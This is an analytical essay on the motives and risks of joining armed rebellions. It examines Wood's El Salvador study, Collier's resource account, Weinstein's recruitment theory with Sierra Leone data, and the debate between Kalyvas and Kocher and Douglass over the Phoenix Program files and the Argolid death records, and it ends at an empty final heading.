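Wood (2003) formally models defiance and the pleasure in agency in *A Model of High-Risk Collective Action by Subordinate Social Actors*, the appendix to her book. The model builds on the economist Thomas Schelling's work on tipping, in which the value to each person of taking part depends on how many others do. In Wood's version, defiance has the same value whatever others do, while the pleasure in agency depends on the action's success. Success is more likely, and taking part is less dangerous, when many people act.

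Suppose a hamlet has 100 adults, with all numbers here invented. Ten value defiance at 60 points. Another 25 value it at only 20, but they also gain one point of pleasure for each other person who takes part. The remaining 65 care about neither. During the terror, the danger of taking part subtracts 50 points for someone who acts alone, and half a point less for each other participant.

The ten defiant people take part even if nobody else does, because 60 is more than 50. Whether the 25 take part depends on the others.

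| Others taking part | Defiance | Agency | Danger during the terror | Gain or loss during the terror | Gain or loss if danger falls by 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 0 | −50 | −30 | −10 |
| 10 | 20 | 10 | −45 | −15 | +5 |
| 20 | 20 | 20 | −40 | 0 | +20 |
| 30 | 20 | 30 | −35 | +15 | +35 |

While only the ten defiant people are active, each of the 25 would lose 15 points by joining, so none of them does. The tipping point is 20 participants. Above that, all of the 25 would do better to join, and participation would settle at 35. The hamlet could therefore have either 10 participants or 35, even if its people, their anger and the army they face were the same in both cases. Wood describes the position of people like the 25 as an assurance game, in which each is willing to act if he is confident that enough others will.

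If the terror eases and the danger falls by 20 points, ten participants are enough to draw in the other 25, since each gains 5 points by joining. If the terror later returns in full, the movement survives, because each of the 25 now has 34 companions and is still 21 points better off taking part. Wood built the model partly to explain why peasant organising in El Salvador, which began in the extraordinary conditions of the terror around 1980 and the military stalemate of the mid-1980s, continued after those conditions had passed.

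A movement can also reach the tipping point if people change their minds about what others will do. Wood draws on work by the philosopher David Lewis and the economist Peyton Young on how conventions form and change. People judge the chances of success by what has happened before, and news can change their view. When the cooperative at the Hacienda California turned back the National Guard, its members were encouraged and then seized the salt flats. Neighbouring cooperatives later joined them in blocking the highway.

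The model shows that the motives Wood describes could produce the pattern she observed, but not that they did, because it assumes the values people place on defiance and agency. If 35 people take part, one can always suppose that 35 felt strongly enough. The model also assumes that peasants weighed the advantages and disadvantages of taking part. Wood quotes the journal of an American volunteer in the 1964 Mississippi civil rights campaign, who calculated that he had a one in fifty chance of being killed, but she is unsure how many Salvadorans made such calculations.

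Wood's account is still easier to test than the "psychic income" that Silver added to Tullock's model. If pride in agency motivates people, participation should spread after successes, even where they bring members no extra land. It should also be stronger among people with a history of subordination. Her history of the five areas she studied fits the first prediction fairly well. Testing the second requires comparisons with other movements, and she offers only a few brief ones.

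### Remembered motives

Wood acknowledges that people who have taken part in a rebellion may later give better reasons for it than they had at the time. Many of her interviews took place in the war's final months or during the ceasefire, when people knew the outcome. She explains why she still relied on interviews at the start of her methods chapter, *Ethnographic Research in the Shadow of Civil War* (2003). Studies of peasant revolts usually draw on official papers or the memoirs of revolutionary leaders, who mostly come from another class. Peasants leave few written records, so she asked those who had supported the insurgency why they had, and others why they had not.

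She has several replies to the doubt about memory. She conducted her interviews in Tenancingo between 1987 and 1991, during the war. Journalists and researchers had visited very few communities in Usulután before, so people there had not rehearsed their stories, as people in some well-visited rebel strongholds seemed to have. She told everyone she had no aid to give, and their enthusiasm did not fade when none arrived. She also cites a 1991 survey of contested areas, in which 69 percent of peasants occupying land thought one should "almost never" trust the army, compared with 19 percent of farmers who owned land.

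The survey is good evidence that a rebellious outlook existed by 1991, but not that it came before the rebellion, because people may have learned to distrust the army when it tried to evict them. The early interviews are better evidence of what came first, though more for pride than for defiance. Wood dates defiance mainly to the terror of 1979 to 1983, and the people she interviewed were recalling those years at least about four years later. She also admits that she cannot tell whether people expected the pleasure in agency when they first took part or only discovered it afterwards. If they discovered it afterwards, it explains why they stayed but not why they started.

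The outcome of the war may also have affected the interviews. In *Explaining Insurgent Collective Action*, Wood (2003) recalls going to meet a few cooperative leaders on the side of a volcano. More than twenty people came, and they talked for four hours because almost everyone wanted to speak. In a review of the book, Anderson (2004) took such openness as a measure of the trust Wood had earned. It probably was, but Wood also observes that supporters felt they had triumphant stories to tell, and that the peace terms let both sides claim a victory of sorts. She sees no comparable pride in Linda Green's study of war widows in Guatemala. Salvadoran peasants might have remembered the same outrage from 1980 with far less pride if they had lost everything.

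### The places she chose and the people who stayed out

Wood did not try to draw a representative sample, which would hardly have been possible in a war. Guerrilla commanders checked her identity before she could work in an area, and organisations on various sides introduced her to people. She could check some of what these people told her. The cooperatives' claims to land matched what she saw on her travels and FMLN, government and United Nations records. She could use those records to confirm that people had taken the land, but not to establish their reasons for taking it.

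She left out areas under firm rebel control, because people there had no choice about supporting the rebels. She also left out areas with no insurgents, although she says that including one would have been the ideal design, because asking peasants about rebellion where landlords and soldiers were watching would have put them in danger. Her reason was good, but it limited her study to places where insurgency had already taken hold. We therefore cannot tell from her evidence whether peasants in quiet districts felt equally outraged. If they did, outrage was not enough to start a revolt.

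A similar difficulty arises within her five areas. The inactive two-thirds had lived under the same landlords as the rebels, and many had seen the same bodies by the road. Her model can explain their inaction in two ways. They may have cared less about defiance, or they may have been waiting for others to move first. Someone who is waiting shares the rebels' convictions and may still act, while someone who never cared will not. In 1982, an observer could not have told the two apart by their behavior, since both stayed at home.

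Francesca Polletta and Edwin Amenta raise the general form of this problem in their conclusion to *Passionate Politics*. They credit Wood with showing that a cool assessment of costs and benefits does not explain the decision to protest. They then ask under what circumstances people fight for dignity instead of material gain, and whether people who talk more about dignity are really less moved by their interests. They warn that a researcher can, in hindsight, describe almost any event before a protest as the moral shock that caused it. The best protection against this would be detailed accounts from people who suffered the same shocks and did nothing. Wood collected some, but found them less rich than the supporters' accounts, and later wrote that she wished she had interviewed more people who stayed out.

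## The resource account and the reply from ideology

The guerrillas gave Wood's insurgents little that they could not have had by staying at home. The economist Paul Collier, who then directed development research at the World Bank, thought such movements could rarely last. In *Economic Causes of Civil Conflict*, Collier (2000) accepts the free-rider argument and concludes that "the collective action problem for a justice-seeking rebellion would usually be insuperable." In his view, a rebellion that does last must be sustained by money. He estimates that the FARC took in about $700 million a year from drugs and kidnapping.

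The money often comes from primary commodities, such as oil, minerals and coffee. These are easy to loot because a mine or a plantation cannot move, and its owner will keep working it even if rebels take much of the profit. The goods also have to travel to a port along roads that rebels can block. Collier compares rebel groups to organised crime, except that rebels need an army because a government will fight to protect its export revenue. A rebel group typically has between 500 and 5,000 members, compared with 20 to 500 in a mafia.

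Rebels usually say they are fighting injustice, but Collier gives this claim little weight because looters would say the same. Looters need foreign sympathisers and recruits who are willing to kill, and few people would support a gang or kill for one. In peace talks in Sierra Leone, which exports diamonds, the rebel leader was offered the vice-presidency but did not settle until he was also promised the ministry of mining.

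### What country statistics can show

Collier's main evidence is a statistical study of civil wars between 1965 and 1999, which he wrote with Anke Hoeffler. They divided the period into five-year spells and asked which features of a country at the start of a spell predicted war during it. They had enough data on 47 wars. A country that was average in every respect had a 14 percent risk of war in five years. The risk rose to 23 percent if its primary commodity exports made up 26 percent of national income, the most dangerous level, and fell to half of one percent if it had no such exports. Inequality and a lack of democratic rights had no significant effect.

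Collier also used these data to test the idea that rebels are the bravest members of a protest that failed to spread. He borrowed a tipping model, much like Wood's, from the economist Timur Kuran. Protest should stall more often in a society divided into many groups, because each group cares less about the others' complaints. If rebels were abandoned protesters, diverse societies should have more rebellions. In fact the most diverse countries had a risk of only about 3 percent, compared with 23 percent for homogeneous ones. But Collier's own explanation is that rebels in a diverse country struggle to recruit a large army whose members have much in common, which would hinder idealists as much as looters.

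These figures show where wars began, not who joined them, and several motives could produce the same pattern. Collier acknowledges this. He distinguishes three versions of his theory, in which rebels want loot, power, or redress for real or imagined wrongs. All three predict war where rebels can finance themselves, and he thinks economists don't need to choose among them. That is reasonable for predicting wars, but it doesn't explain why anyone joins.

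Some of the measures can also be interpreted in more than one way. In a later version of the model, presented in *Understanding Civil War* (Collier and Sambanis 2005), the risk of war falls the longer a country has been at peace. This could be because weapons rust and military skills are lost, or because hatreds fade. Low school enrolment is supposed to show that young men give up little income by fighting, but it could equally indicate neglect by the state. In a version without the economic measures, more democratic countries had a lower risk of war. Even the link between commodity exports and war depends on the statistical model. These exports averaged 14.9 percent of national income before periods with a war and 16.9 percent before peaceful ones. The danger appears only after adjusting for other differences and allowing the risk to rise and then fall as exports' share of income grows.

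Ross (2006), in *A Closer Look at Oil, Diamonds, and Civil War*, lists similar weaknesses in this research, including poor measurement and uncertainty about how resources lead to war. With better measures, he still found that countries with more oil, gas and diamond wealth had more civil wars, so the connection seems sound, though the mechanism is less clear. Collier and Hoeffler (2005), in *Resource Rents, Governance, and Conflict*, calculated resource rents, the surplus after production costs, which should be what a looter wants. When they put rents and commodity exports into the same model, only exports predicted war. They concluded that rents lead to war mostly by encouraging bad government, which slows growth. They call themselves agnostic about greed and find feasibility a more convincing explanation.

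Kalyvas and Kocher reject Collier's starting point because they doubt that joining is always riskier than staying out. They add that explanations based on opportunity assume that rebels have solved the problem but don't explain how.

### Paid recruits and committed recruits

The political scientist Jeremy Weinstein studied armed groups rather than countries. His book *Inside Rebellion* asks why some rebels treat civilians with restraint while others rob, rape and mutilate them, and attributes the difference to whom each group recruited. The book's introduction, *Varieties of Rebellion* (Weinstein 2006), divides potential recruits into "investors", who are committed to the cause and will make sacrifices now for rewards later, and "consumers", who want something immediately. Recruits know which type they are, but the leader does not. Economists call this problem adverse selection, in which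 an offer attracts the people one would least like to accept it. It matters particularly in armed groups because fighters usually work with little supervision, as *Who Can We Trust with a Gun?* observes of militias.

What leaders can offer recruits depends on the resources they start with. Weinstein distinguishes economic endowments, such as minerals, drug profits or a foreign patron, from social endowments, which are the beliefs, norms and ties that people share through religion, ethnicity or ideology. A group with money can pay recruits at once, while one without it can only make promises, which people will believe only if they have some reason to trust the leaders, such as a shared identity or belief.

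Suppose a hundred young men live near a rebel camp and ten of them are committed. For a committed man, taking part in the cause, together with the leaders' promises, is worth 60 points. For each of the other ninety, the opportunists, it is worth 10. The danger and hardship of serving cost every recruit 40. (The numbers are again invented.)

| What the group does | Gain or loss for a committed man | Gain or loss for an opportunist |
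|---|---|---|
| Offers no pay | +20 | −30 |
| Offers pay worth 50 | +70 | +20 |
| Offers the same pay, after an entry requirement that costs 30 | +40 | −10 |

Only the ten committed men join if the leader offers no pay, so he doesn't have to screen them. If he does pay, all hundred join, and he cannot tell which ten he can rely on.

The last row shows how a demanding entry requirement, which might be several months of unpaid work or a dangerous first task, separates committed men from opportunists. It works if the burden is greater than what an opportunist would gain by getting in but smaller than what a committed man would gain, which here means anything between 20 and 70 points. A rich group could therefore screen its recruits too, but it would have ten men instead of a hundred. Collier notes that a new rebel group has to grow quickly to survive against the army, so a leader with money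 may well prefer the hundred.

Payment leaves the ten outnumbered but does not in itself drive them away. If the others' looting convinced them that the cause was lost, its value to them would fall from 60 points to nothing. They would still gain 10 points by staying, but only because of the pay, so they too would have become opportunists.

Weinstein's 2005 article, *Resources and the Information Problem in Rebel Recruitment*, describes this as a resource curse for rebels, like the one that corrupts governments in oil- or mineral-rich countries. Collier and Hoeffler compare it to Gresham's law, that bad money drives out good. They also draw a bleak conclusion that Weinstein had left implicit. If mineral wealth produces corrupt governments, people in mineral-rich countries have the most reason to rebel. But rebellion there also attracts the most opportunists, so when idealists start a rebellion,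 opportunists are likely to outnumber them as it grows. Collier and Hoeffler regarded this as a hypothesis that still needed testing across countries.

The membership then limits what leaders can do. In Weinstein's account, committed members share norms that help keep order, so leaders can let local commanders make decisions. These leaders can also bargain with villagers for food, because villagers have some reason to expect them to keep their word. Leaders of opportunists have to tolerate theft and abuse or lose their men. Villagers resist, the fighters retaliate, and both sides come to expect the worst. Weinstein thinks a group of opportunists can seldom reform, whereas a committed group that suffers a severe shock may become opportunistic.

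### Uganda, Mozambique and Peru

Weinstein interviewed nearly two hundred fighters and civilians in three countries. He compared four organisations, one of them a regional branch of another. The details of early recruitment come from *Recruitment*, a later chapter of the book (Weinstein 2006).

| Group | Main initial resource | Early recruits | Violence against civilians |
|---|---|---|---|
| National Resistance Army, Uganda | Ethnic ties | Educated students, found through a secret urban network | Limited and selective |
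| Renamo, Mozambique | A foreign patron | Discontented exiles in Rhodesia, who were also offered salaries | Indiscriminate and brutal |
| Shining Path, Peru (national organisation) | Communist ideology | Highland peasants taught in its schools | Selective |
| Shining Path, Upper Huallaga Valley | Drug trade | Anyone in the coca-growing area who wanted to join | Selective at first, later indiscriminate |

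A Ugandan villager whom Weinstein calls Samuel first saw the National Resistance Army at two in the morning, when he and his father were looking for stray cattle. A local leader among the rebels asked the two men for support and warned that anyone who reported the group would be killed along with his children. They began supplying food. Later the rebels had villagers elect councils, which kept watch for government troops and chose recruits. The councils rejected thieves and idlers, whom a distant commander could not have identified.

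In Mozambique, a man Weinstein calls Luis was seventeen when Renamo entered his village in 1979. The rebels cut off a local leader's ear, killed seven people in public and took away young boys. A commander later held a meeting to explain the war. People in the area had reason to listen, since many thought the government favoured southerners, and many disliked its socialist programme for the countryside. But the robbery and rape continued, and Luis said he understood what the rebels were fighting for but could not make sense of their brutality.

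These accounts support Weinstein's view that the groups behaved very differently, but are less clear about why people took part. Samuel and his father first helped under threat, and the government's killings and rapes then made them firm supporters. This fits explanations based on security and outrage at least as well as one based on resources. Renamo's first recruits had political complaints as well as salaries, and most had already fought for the Portuguese against the movement that now governed Mozambique. The boys Renamo abducted were neither investors nor consumers. If a group fills its ranks by force, we cannot infer from its members' behaviour what kind of person its money attracted.

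Peru offers the best comparison, because the two branches of the Shining Path had the same doctrine and fought the same state. The branch in the Upper Huallaga Valley had drug money and accepted everyone, and it became notorious for indiscipline. Doctrine alone evidently did not keep its members in order. But the valley differed from the highlands in other ways, so this comparison alone cannot show how much of the difference in discipline was due to recruitment.

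The Shining Path's national organisation also shows that committed recruits are not necessarily restrained. Its leaders adopted violence as a way of cleansing the countryside, and its disciplined members carried this out systematically. Discipline made the violence more selective, but how many people the group killed depended on what its leaders wanted. The war as a whole killed an estimated 69,280 people, and the difference between the numbers killed by the rebels and by the state was not statistically significant.

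### The test in Sierra Leone

*Handling and Manhandling Civilians in Civil War* (Humphreys and Weinstein 2006) tests the theory on more than four groups. It uses a survey of 1,043 former fighters from all five factions in Sierra Leone's civil war, carried out in the summer of 2003, just over a year after the war ended. The main rebel group was the Revolutionary United Front (RUF), and the largest force opposing it was the Civil Defense Forces (CDF), a pro-government militia.

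Humphreys and Weinstein treat restraint as a free-rider problem inside the armed group. A fighter who robs a farmer keeps the goods, but if the farmer flees, the whole unit loses his future harvests and cooperation. A unit should therefore behave better if its members share a goal or can punish one another.

Because a war crimes tribunal had just begun work, the interviewers asked how each person's unit had behaved in one randomly chosen period of the war, rather than about the person's own crimes. Humphreys and Weinstein then combined the answers of people who had served in the same faction and area at the same time, typically five to fifteen people. They used eight questions to build an index of abuse from 0 to 1. The questions covered how the unit got its food, whether a member would have been punished for stealing from a civilian, raping one or amputating a limb, and whether the group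 gave any education or political training. They measured material incentives using reports that recruits had been promised money or diamonds.

The table gives the estimated change in the abuse index for a one-point rise in each measure. The measures have different scales, so the figures are best compared across each row. An asterisk marks an estimate statistically indistinguishable from zero.

| Feature of the unit | Considered alone | Comparing units of the same faction | Also adjusting for other features |
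|---|---|---|---|
| Promises of money or diamonds | 0.68 | 0.30 | 0.24 |
| Friends, relatives and neighbours in the unit | −0.37 | −0.04* | −0.01* |
| Same ethnicity as local civilians | −0.23 | −0.02* | −0.01* |
| Punishment of offences within the unit | −1.05 | −0.77 | −0.75 |

Units that had attracted recruits with money or diamonds were more abusive, as Weinstein's theory predicts. Comparing only units of the same faction removes more than half of this association, because the CDF both promised recruits less and was less abusive. The remainder is still substantial and comes mainly from differences among RUF units. The other two kinds of social tie seem to matter only because they were more common in the CDF.

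Ethnically mixed units were also more abusive. When Humphreys and Weinstein added ethnic mixture to their models, the estimate for material incentives changed little but became less precise, and in two of the four models it was no longer distinguishable from zero. Ethnic unity is not enough to ensure restraint either. The Liberian rebel group ULIMO split along ethnic lines, which should have made each half more cohesive, but Lidow writes in *Violent Order* that the split led to a wave of looting, massacres and abuse.

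The strong result for punishment partly reflects how Humphreys and Weinstein measured punishment. They asked whether fighters would be punished for offences such as raping or robbing members of their own unit, and the abuse index includes questions about punishment for some of the same offences against civilians. A person who remembered his unit as strict would probably give similar answers to both. The index also mainly records what a unit permitted rather than what its members did.

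Adjusting for discipline may also hide part of the effect of payment. In Weinstein's theory, paid recruits are abusive largely because their leaders cannot discipline them, so comparing equally disciplined units leaves out some of the harm that payment is supposed to cause. On the other hand, the survey cannot rule out that abuse came before payment. A unit that already lived by looting would have had more to promise recruits.

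RUF units were relatively restrained in the diamond area around Kono and most abusive north of the capital. This fits Humphreys and Weinstein's suggestion that fighters have more reason to spare people who will produce something worth taking later. Resource wealth may therefore encourage restraint even if it also attracts the wrong recruits.

The survey supports Weinstein's claim about behaviour, since units whose recruits had been promised money or diamonds were more permissive. It gives less support to his claim about character, because it does not show that those recruits cared less about the cause. *Who Fights?* (Humphreys and Weinstein 2008) examines why people joined in Sierra Leone and finds some support for every rival theory.

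### Ideology as a tool and as a commitment

In Weinstein's theory, belief is one of the resources a group may start with. He expected critics to say that this gives too little weight to ideas and leaders. He does not deny that they matter, but replies that scholars must also explain why strong leaders and strong ideologies emerge in some rebellions and not in others. He thinks initial resources help explain this.

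Francisco Gutiérrez Sanín and Elisabeth Wood gave the best-known reply in *Ideology in Civil War* (2014). They argue that leaders use ideology to recruit members, discipline them and give people with different motives a common purpose. They also argue that some groups are committed to their ideology, and so rule out some strategies even when these would be more useful. Weinstein's theory can accommodate the use of ideology as a tool fairly easily, but commitment is harder to accommodate, since two groups with the same resources could then behave differently because they believed different things.

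Collier's own evidence shows a rebel group using ideology as a tool. The Eritrean People's Liberation Front recruited from a population of barely two million and had little foreign support, yet it defeated an Ethiopian army of more than 400,000. It regularly took recruits away from the front for six months of political instruction. Collier cites this instruction to show that rebel groups manufacture a sense of grievance, whether or not it is justified. But if fighters must believe in a cause to fight well, money alone cannot sustain a rebellion. *Recruitment and Allegiance* (2002), a formal study of rebel organisation by the political scientist Scott Gates, likewise includes ideology among the things that help keep a group's members from defecting.

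The Eritrean case also suggests that recruits can acquire commitment after they join. Weinstein's theory treats commitment as something recruits bring with them, so a leader who admits opportunists cannot make them committed later. If training can turn opportunists into believers, a rich group might pay people to join and then teach them to believe in its cause. Weinstein's own cases offer some support for this. The National Resistance Army took captured informers into the forest for political instruction, welcomed those who admitted their guilt and agreed to support it, and killed the rest. A declaration of support made under that threat is poor evidence of belief. The Shining Path taught peasants its ideology in its own schools and recruited from them, so it had to create much of the shared belief that Weinstein counts among its initial resources.

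Commitment is harder to detect, because a group's principles and interests often lead to the same behavior. Rebels who spare civilians may think killing them is wrong, or may just need their food. The clearest evidence would be a group that kept to its principles when they conflicted with its interests. The Shining Path's campaign to cleanse the countryside might be an example of ideology shaping violence, since the group's poverty alone does not explain why it chose that aim. But its leaders may also have expected terror to work.

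The survival of groups full of opportunists may depend more on the state than on their members. Fighters who joined for quick rewards have little reason to stay once a capable army makes the work dangerous. In Mozambique, a government counterattack drove Renamo out of Luis's village after three months, but when the rebels returned in 1982, neither the soldiers nor the local militia could stop them. Collier also attributes the link between poverty and war partly to the weakness of poor governments. In the early 1980s, Ghana and Uganda raised only about 6 percent of national income in taxes, compared with around 40 percent in most rich countries, which left them little to spend on defence. Weinstein limited his comparison to states that were weak in the countryside but still a real threat to the rebels, and he accepts that where there is hardly any state, almost anyone can start a rebellion.

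The security account raises another difficulty for Weinstein's theory, in which a group that cannot pay attracts mostly committed recruits because nobody else would accept the danger. If soldiers are killing people who stay at home, a group without money can still offer protection, a club good that costs it little money. Suppose each of the ninety opportunists in the invented example would lose 40 points by staying out, the same as by serving. Joining without pay would then leave each of them 10 points better off than if they stayed out, and the leader would again have a hundred recruits, only ten of them committed. A lack of money screens out opportunists only where staying at home is reasonably safe.

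Committed recruits do not seem to make rebels more successful either. Among more than two hundred groups active between 1989 and 2011, those that recruited mainly with ideological appeals were not clearly more or less likely to win or reach a peace agreement than those that relied on material rewards. A group with a cause and no money may have loyal fighters but too few weapons. Its fighters may also reject a compromise that recruits who joined for pay would accept.

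## Was joining more dangerous than staying out?

How much courage it takes to join depends on how dangerous it is to stay out. Kalyvas and Kocher tried to measure the risks of joining and of staying out using a police database from South Vietnam and death records from a region of Greece. The evidence from El Salvador is mostly interviews with survivors.

### The Phoenix files

The South Vietnamese government and its American advisers created the Phoenix Program in 1968 to coordinate dozens of police and intelligence efforts against the Viet Cong's secret political organisation. It targeted people such as party officials, tax collectors and couriers, not full-time fighters. Officials spoke of "neutralizing" a suspect, which could mean killing him, capturing him or getting him to defect. By the end of 1972, the program's database covered about 73,700 people, of whom 15,438 were dead.

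Kalyvas and Kocher regarded Phoenix as a hard case for their theory, because a well-funded bureaucracy was trying to target the right people. From the start of 1971, the database also recorded how strong the evidence against each suspect was. A suspect counted as "confirmed" if three independent sources, or one irrefutable source, had identified him as a Viet Cong agent, and as "unconfirmed" otherwise. The table shows what had happened to the two groups by the time the database closed.

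| Outcome | Confirmed (8,079 people) | Unconfirmed (50,889 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Killed | 4.5% | 20.3% |
| Captured | 1.3% | 32.2% |
| Defected | 0.2% | 15.3% |
| Still at large | 93.9% | 32.1% |

On these figures, an unconfirmed suspect was more than four times as likely to die as a confirmed one, and nearly 24 times as likely to end up in custody. Consistent with their theory, Kalyvas and Kocher argue that most confirmed suspects were real agents, who had warnings and hiding places, while the unconfirmed included many innocent people who slept at home. Hardly any confirmed suspects defected, as one would expect of committed agents.

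### Five equations and six unknowns

To estimate how many of the victims were innocent, Kalyvas and Kocher divided each group into agents and innocents. Let *V*₁ and *I*₁ be the numbers of agents and innocents among the unconfirmed, and *V*₂ and *I*₂ the numbers among the confirmed. Let *p* be the chance that the security forces killed or captured an agent, and *q* the chance that they killed or captured an innocent person. The model is then:

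1. *V*₁ + *I*₁ = 50,889
2. *V*₂ + *I*₂ = 8,079
3. *pV*₂ + *qI*₂ = 475
4. *pV*₁ + *qI*₁ = 26,733
5. (*I*₁ / *V*₁) ÷ (*I*₂ / *V*₂) = 26.14

The first two equations assume that everyone on the list was either an agent or innocent. The next two add up the people killed or captured in each group. They assume that *p* and *q* were the same in both groups, so that a person's risk depended on whether he was an agent and not on whether the police had confirmed him.

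The number in the fifth equation comes from the outcomes. Among the unconfirmed, about 1.6 people were killed or captured for each one still at large. Among the confirmed, the ratio was only 0.06, about 26 times lower. Kalyvas and Kocher assume that the ratio of innocents to agents differed between the groups by the same factor.

Five equations are not enough to determine six unknowns, so Kalyvas and Kocher considered every way of splitting the two groups into whole numbers of agents and innocents. They kept the splits for which *p* and *q* lay between 0 and 1 and the factor was within half a point of 26.14. Thousands of splits remained, all within a fairly narrow range.

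| | Fewest innocent victims | Intermediate solution | Most innocent victims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents on the list | 32,449 | 27,650 | 23,211 |
| Innocents' risk of death or capture | 99.9% | 85.6% | 76.1% |
| Agents' risk of death or capture | 2.1% | 1.2% | almost 0 |
| Innocents killed or captured | 26,519 | 26,864 | 27,207 |
| Agents killed or captured | 689 | 344 | 1 |

Even in the first column, the program killed or captured 38 innocent people for every agent. When Kalyvas and Kocher repeated the calculation for killings alone, their lowest estimate was 8,811 innocents and 1,896 agents, or about 4.6 innocents per agent (they round it to 4.7). Their intermediate estimate was about 10 innocents per agent.

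This result rests mostly on the assumption that agents ran the same risk in both groups. The security forces killed or captured only 5.9 percent of the confirmed suspects. If agents were at least as hard to catch as innocents, the forces caught no more than 5.9 percent of all the agents on the list, and the great majority of the other people they caught must have been innocent. Without the fifth equation, the other four still imply nearly 13 innocents for every agent.

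The fifth equation goes further and sets the groups' difference in guilt equal to the difference in their fates, so guilt or innocence has to explain the whole gap. But a list with no innocent people could produce the same table if the confirmed agents were harder to catch for some other reason, such as rank. Thomas Thayer, a Defense Department analyst during the war, thought Phoenix caught the Viet Cong's rank and file but missed its leaders.

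Kalyvas and Kocher have a reasonable answer to Thayer. They argue that the Viet Cong would have guarded its leaders' identities most closely, which should have made leaders harder to confirm. The database also listed about 40 percent of both groups as Communist Party members. The gap persisted when they compared suspects with the same party status, or suspects at the same level of the organisation.

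Alternatively, suspects may have become confirmed because they survived. Everyone may have entered the database as unconfirmed, with a third source identifying only those who stayed free for long enough. Kalyvas and Kocher cannot rule this out, because the database does not give dates of entry or confirmation, but they offer two reasons for doubting it. First, officials kept adding to the files of people they had captured, and interrogation should have confirmed many of them, yet captured suspects were even less likely to be confirmed than dead ones. Second, the fates of confirmed and unconfirmed suspects should have become more alike as the police gathered evidence, but the gap was still wide in November 1972.

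### The blank field

Douglass (2015), in *Understanding Civil War Violence through Military Intelligence*, re-examined the same database and found a simpler explanation, which was that the database combined two kinds of record. Officials opened 25,638 "biographical" records while the suspect was still free. They opened the other 48,074 only after a suspect had died, been detained or defected, and these records described what had happened to him.

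Only the first kind of record was meant to show whether a suspect was confirmed. The original IBM computer stored the answer as a 1 or a 0, and archivists changed every 0 to "No" when they converted the files to a modern format. So all 48,074 people in the second kind of record looked unconfirmed, although nobody had recorded an answer for them. Most of the "unconfirmed" suspects were in that group because the security forces had already dealt with them.

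Douglass concludes that the database cannot support the comparison Kalyvas and Kocher wanted to make. The published totals do allow a rough version of it, restricted to suspects whose records officials opened while they were free. If Douglass is right, all 8,079 confirmed suspects belong here, and 492 of them, or 6.1 percent, later died, went into custody or defected. That leaves about 17,560 unconfirmed suspects, of whom about 1,200, or 6.9 percent, met one of those fates. The gap almost disappears. (Even these figures are uncertain, since Douglass suspects that some of the later updates are coding errors.)

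The error also undermines both replies to the survival objection. Few captured suspects were listed as confirmed because that field was blank in most of their records, regardless of what interrogators learned. Officials also opened new records every month for people they had just caught, which kept the groups' fates from converging.

Defectors counted as unconfirmed suspects could also be longtime party members. Douglass matched one database entry to an interrogation report on To Van Xiem, who had joined the Viet Minh in 1950 and the party a year later. The party sent him south in 1966. In March 1971 he gave himself up, complaining of hardship and short rations, and he later gave interrogators details of 52 other people. He was not on any blacklist, and officials opened his record four days after he defected. After twenty years in the party, he would count in the table as an unconfirmed suspect,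 a group that Kalyvas and Kocher took to be mostly innocent or uncommitted.

The estimates of 38 and 4.7 innocents per agent therefore have no support, but that does not mean Phoenix was accurate. More than half of the people it neutralised were previously unknown to the security forces, and informers with private grudges supplied many of the names. American officers in Iraq told the Red Cross in 2004 that between 70 and 90 percent of their detainees were there by mistake, so even a rich army can detain innocent people on a large scale. The share of Phoenix's victims who were innocent cannot be determined from this database.

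Some figures suggest that membership was dangerous. Among people the program neutralised, more than half of the full party members died, compared with about one in nine of those listed as non-members. This is weak evidence, because officials decided who counted as a member, sometimes after the person was dead. Douglass thinks the program posed a credible risk to rebels who might otherwise have operated openly, and to civilians thinking of joining them.

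Even a perfect count of the innocent people on the list would not show whether joining was safer, because most civilians were never on it. Suppose South Vietnam had 100,000 Viet Cong agents and 5 million other adults, both invented figures. In the intermediate solution for killings, Phoenix killed 948 agents and 9,759 innocents, or one agent in 105 and one other adult in 512. An agent would then have been nearly five times as likely to be killed by Phoenix. Kalyvas and Kocher acknowledge that to say who was safer overall, they would need to know how many Viet Cong there were and how many people died in other ways.

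### The Argolid, 1943–44

The Greek evidence is better because it covers the fighters and civilians of a whole region. In the Argolid, in southern Greece, the Communist-led resistance army ELAS fought the German occupiers and the local militias they supported. Kalyvas and Kocher used archives to count the deaths between September 1943, when the conflict there began, and the German withdrawal a year later. The Germans and the militias killed 353 people, and the rebels killed 372. About nine in ten victims were men aged 18 to 45.

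| Group | Number of men | Killed | Share killed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Military-age men, killed as civilians | 13,542 | 653 | 4.82% |
| Local rebels | about 500 | 20 | 4.00% |
| Local militiamen | about 300 | 14 | 4.67% |
| All local combatants | about 800 | 34 | 4.25% |

The 653 civilian deaths are the 318 men killed by the Germans and militias plus the 335 killed by the rebels. The article gives the second number as 353, apparently a slip, because nine-tenths of 372 is 335 and only 335 produces the article's percentages.

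Combatants died at a slightly lower rate than civilians, but the difference is too small to support Kalyvas and Kocher's conclusion that it was clearly safer to be a combatant. If the 800 combatants had died at the civilian rate, there would have been about 39 deaths instead of 34, and chance could easily account for a difference of five. Their underlying risk could plausibly have been anywhere from about 3 to 6 percent.

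They also offer a more dramatic comparison, in which 4.82 percent of military-age men died as civilians and only 0.25 percent as combatants. The second figure divides the 34 combatant deaths by all 13,542 men, most of whom never fought, so it measures how rare combatants were, not how much danger they faced. Even if all 800 combatants had died, the figure would have been only 5.9 percent.

The number of rebels is also uncertain. The local ELAS regiment had about 500 men before the Germans left, but it recruited from neighbouring Korinthia as well as the Argolid. Kalyvas and Kocher appear to have divided the 20 local deaths by the strength of the whole regiment. If fewer than about 415 of its men came from the Argolid, the local rebels died at a higher rate than civilians did. If only half did, the rebels' death rate was 8 percent. Men who joined partway through the year also spent less time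 at risk as fighters than civilians spent at risk, which makes fighting look safer than it was.

Even so, staying at home was not safe. In a single year, about one in twenty of the Argolid's military-age men died as civilians. If 8 percent of rebels died, joining would have raised a man's risk of death by only about three percentage points. The Argolid is good evidence that the two risks can be similar, but not that joining was safer.

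Kalyvas and Kocher conclude from lists of the dead and more than 150 interviews that most of the civilians killed had done little for either side beyond what the group in control of their village required. Civilians who helped the rebels were in no more danger than those who didn't. The Germans and the militias killed most of their victims by shooting at people fleeing their villages, without checking who had done what.

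### Danger in El Salvador

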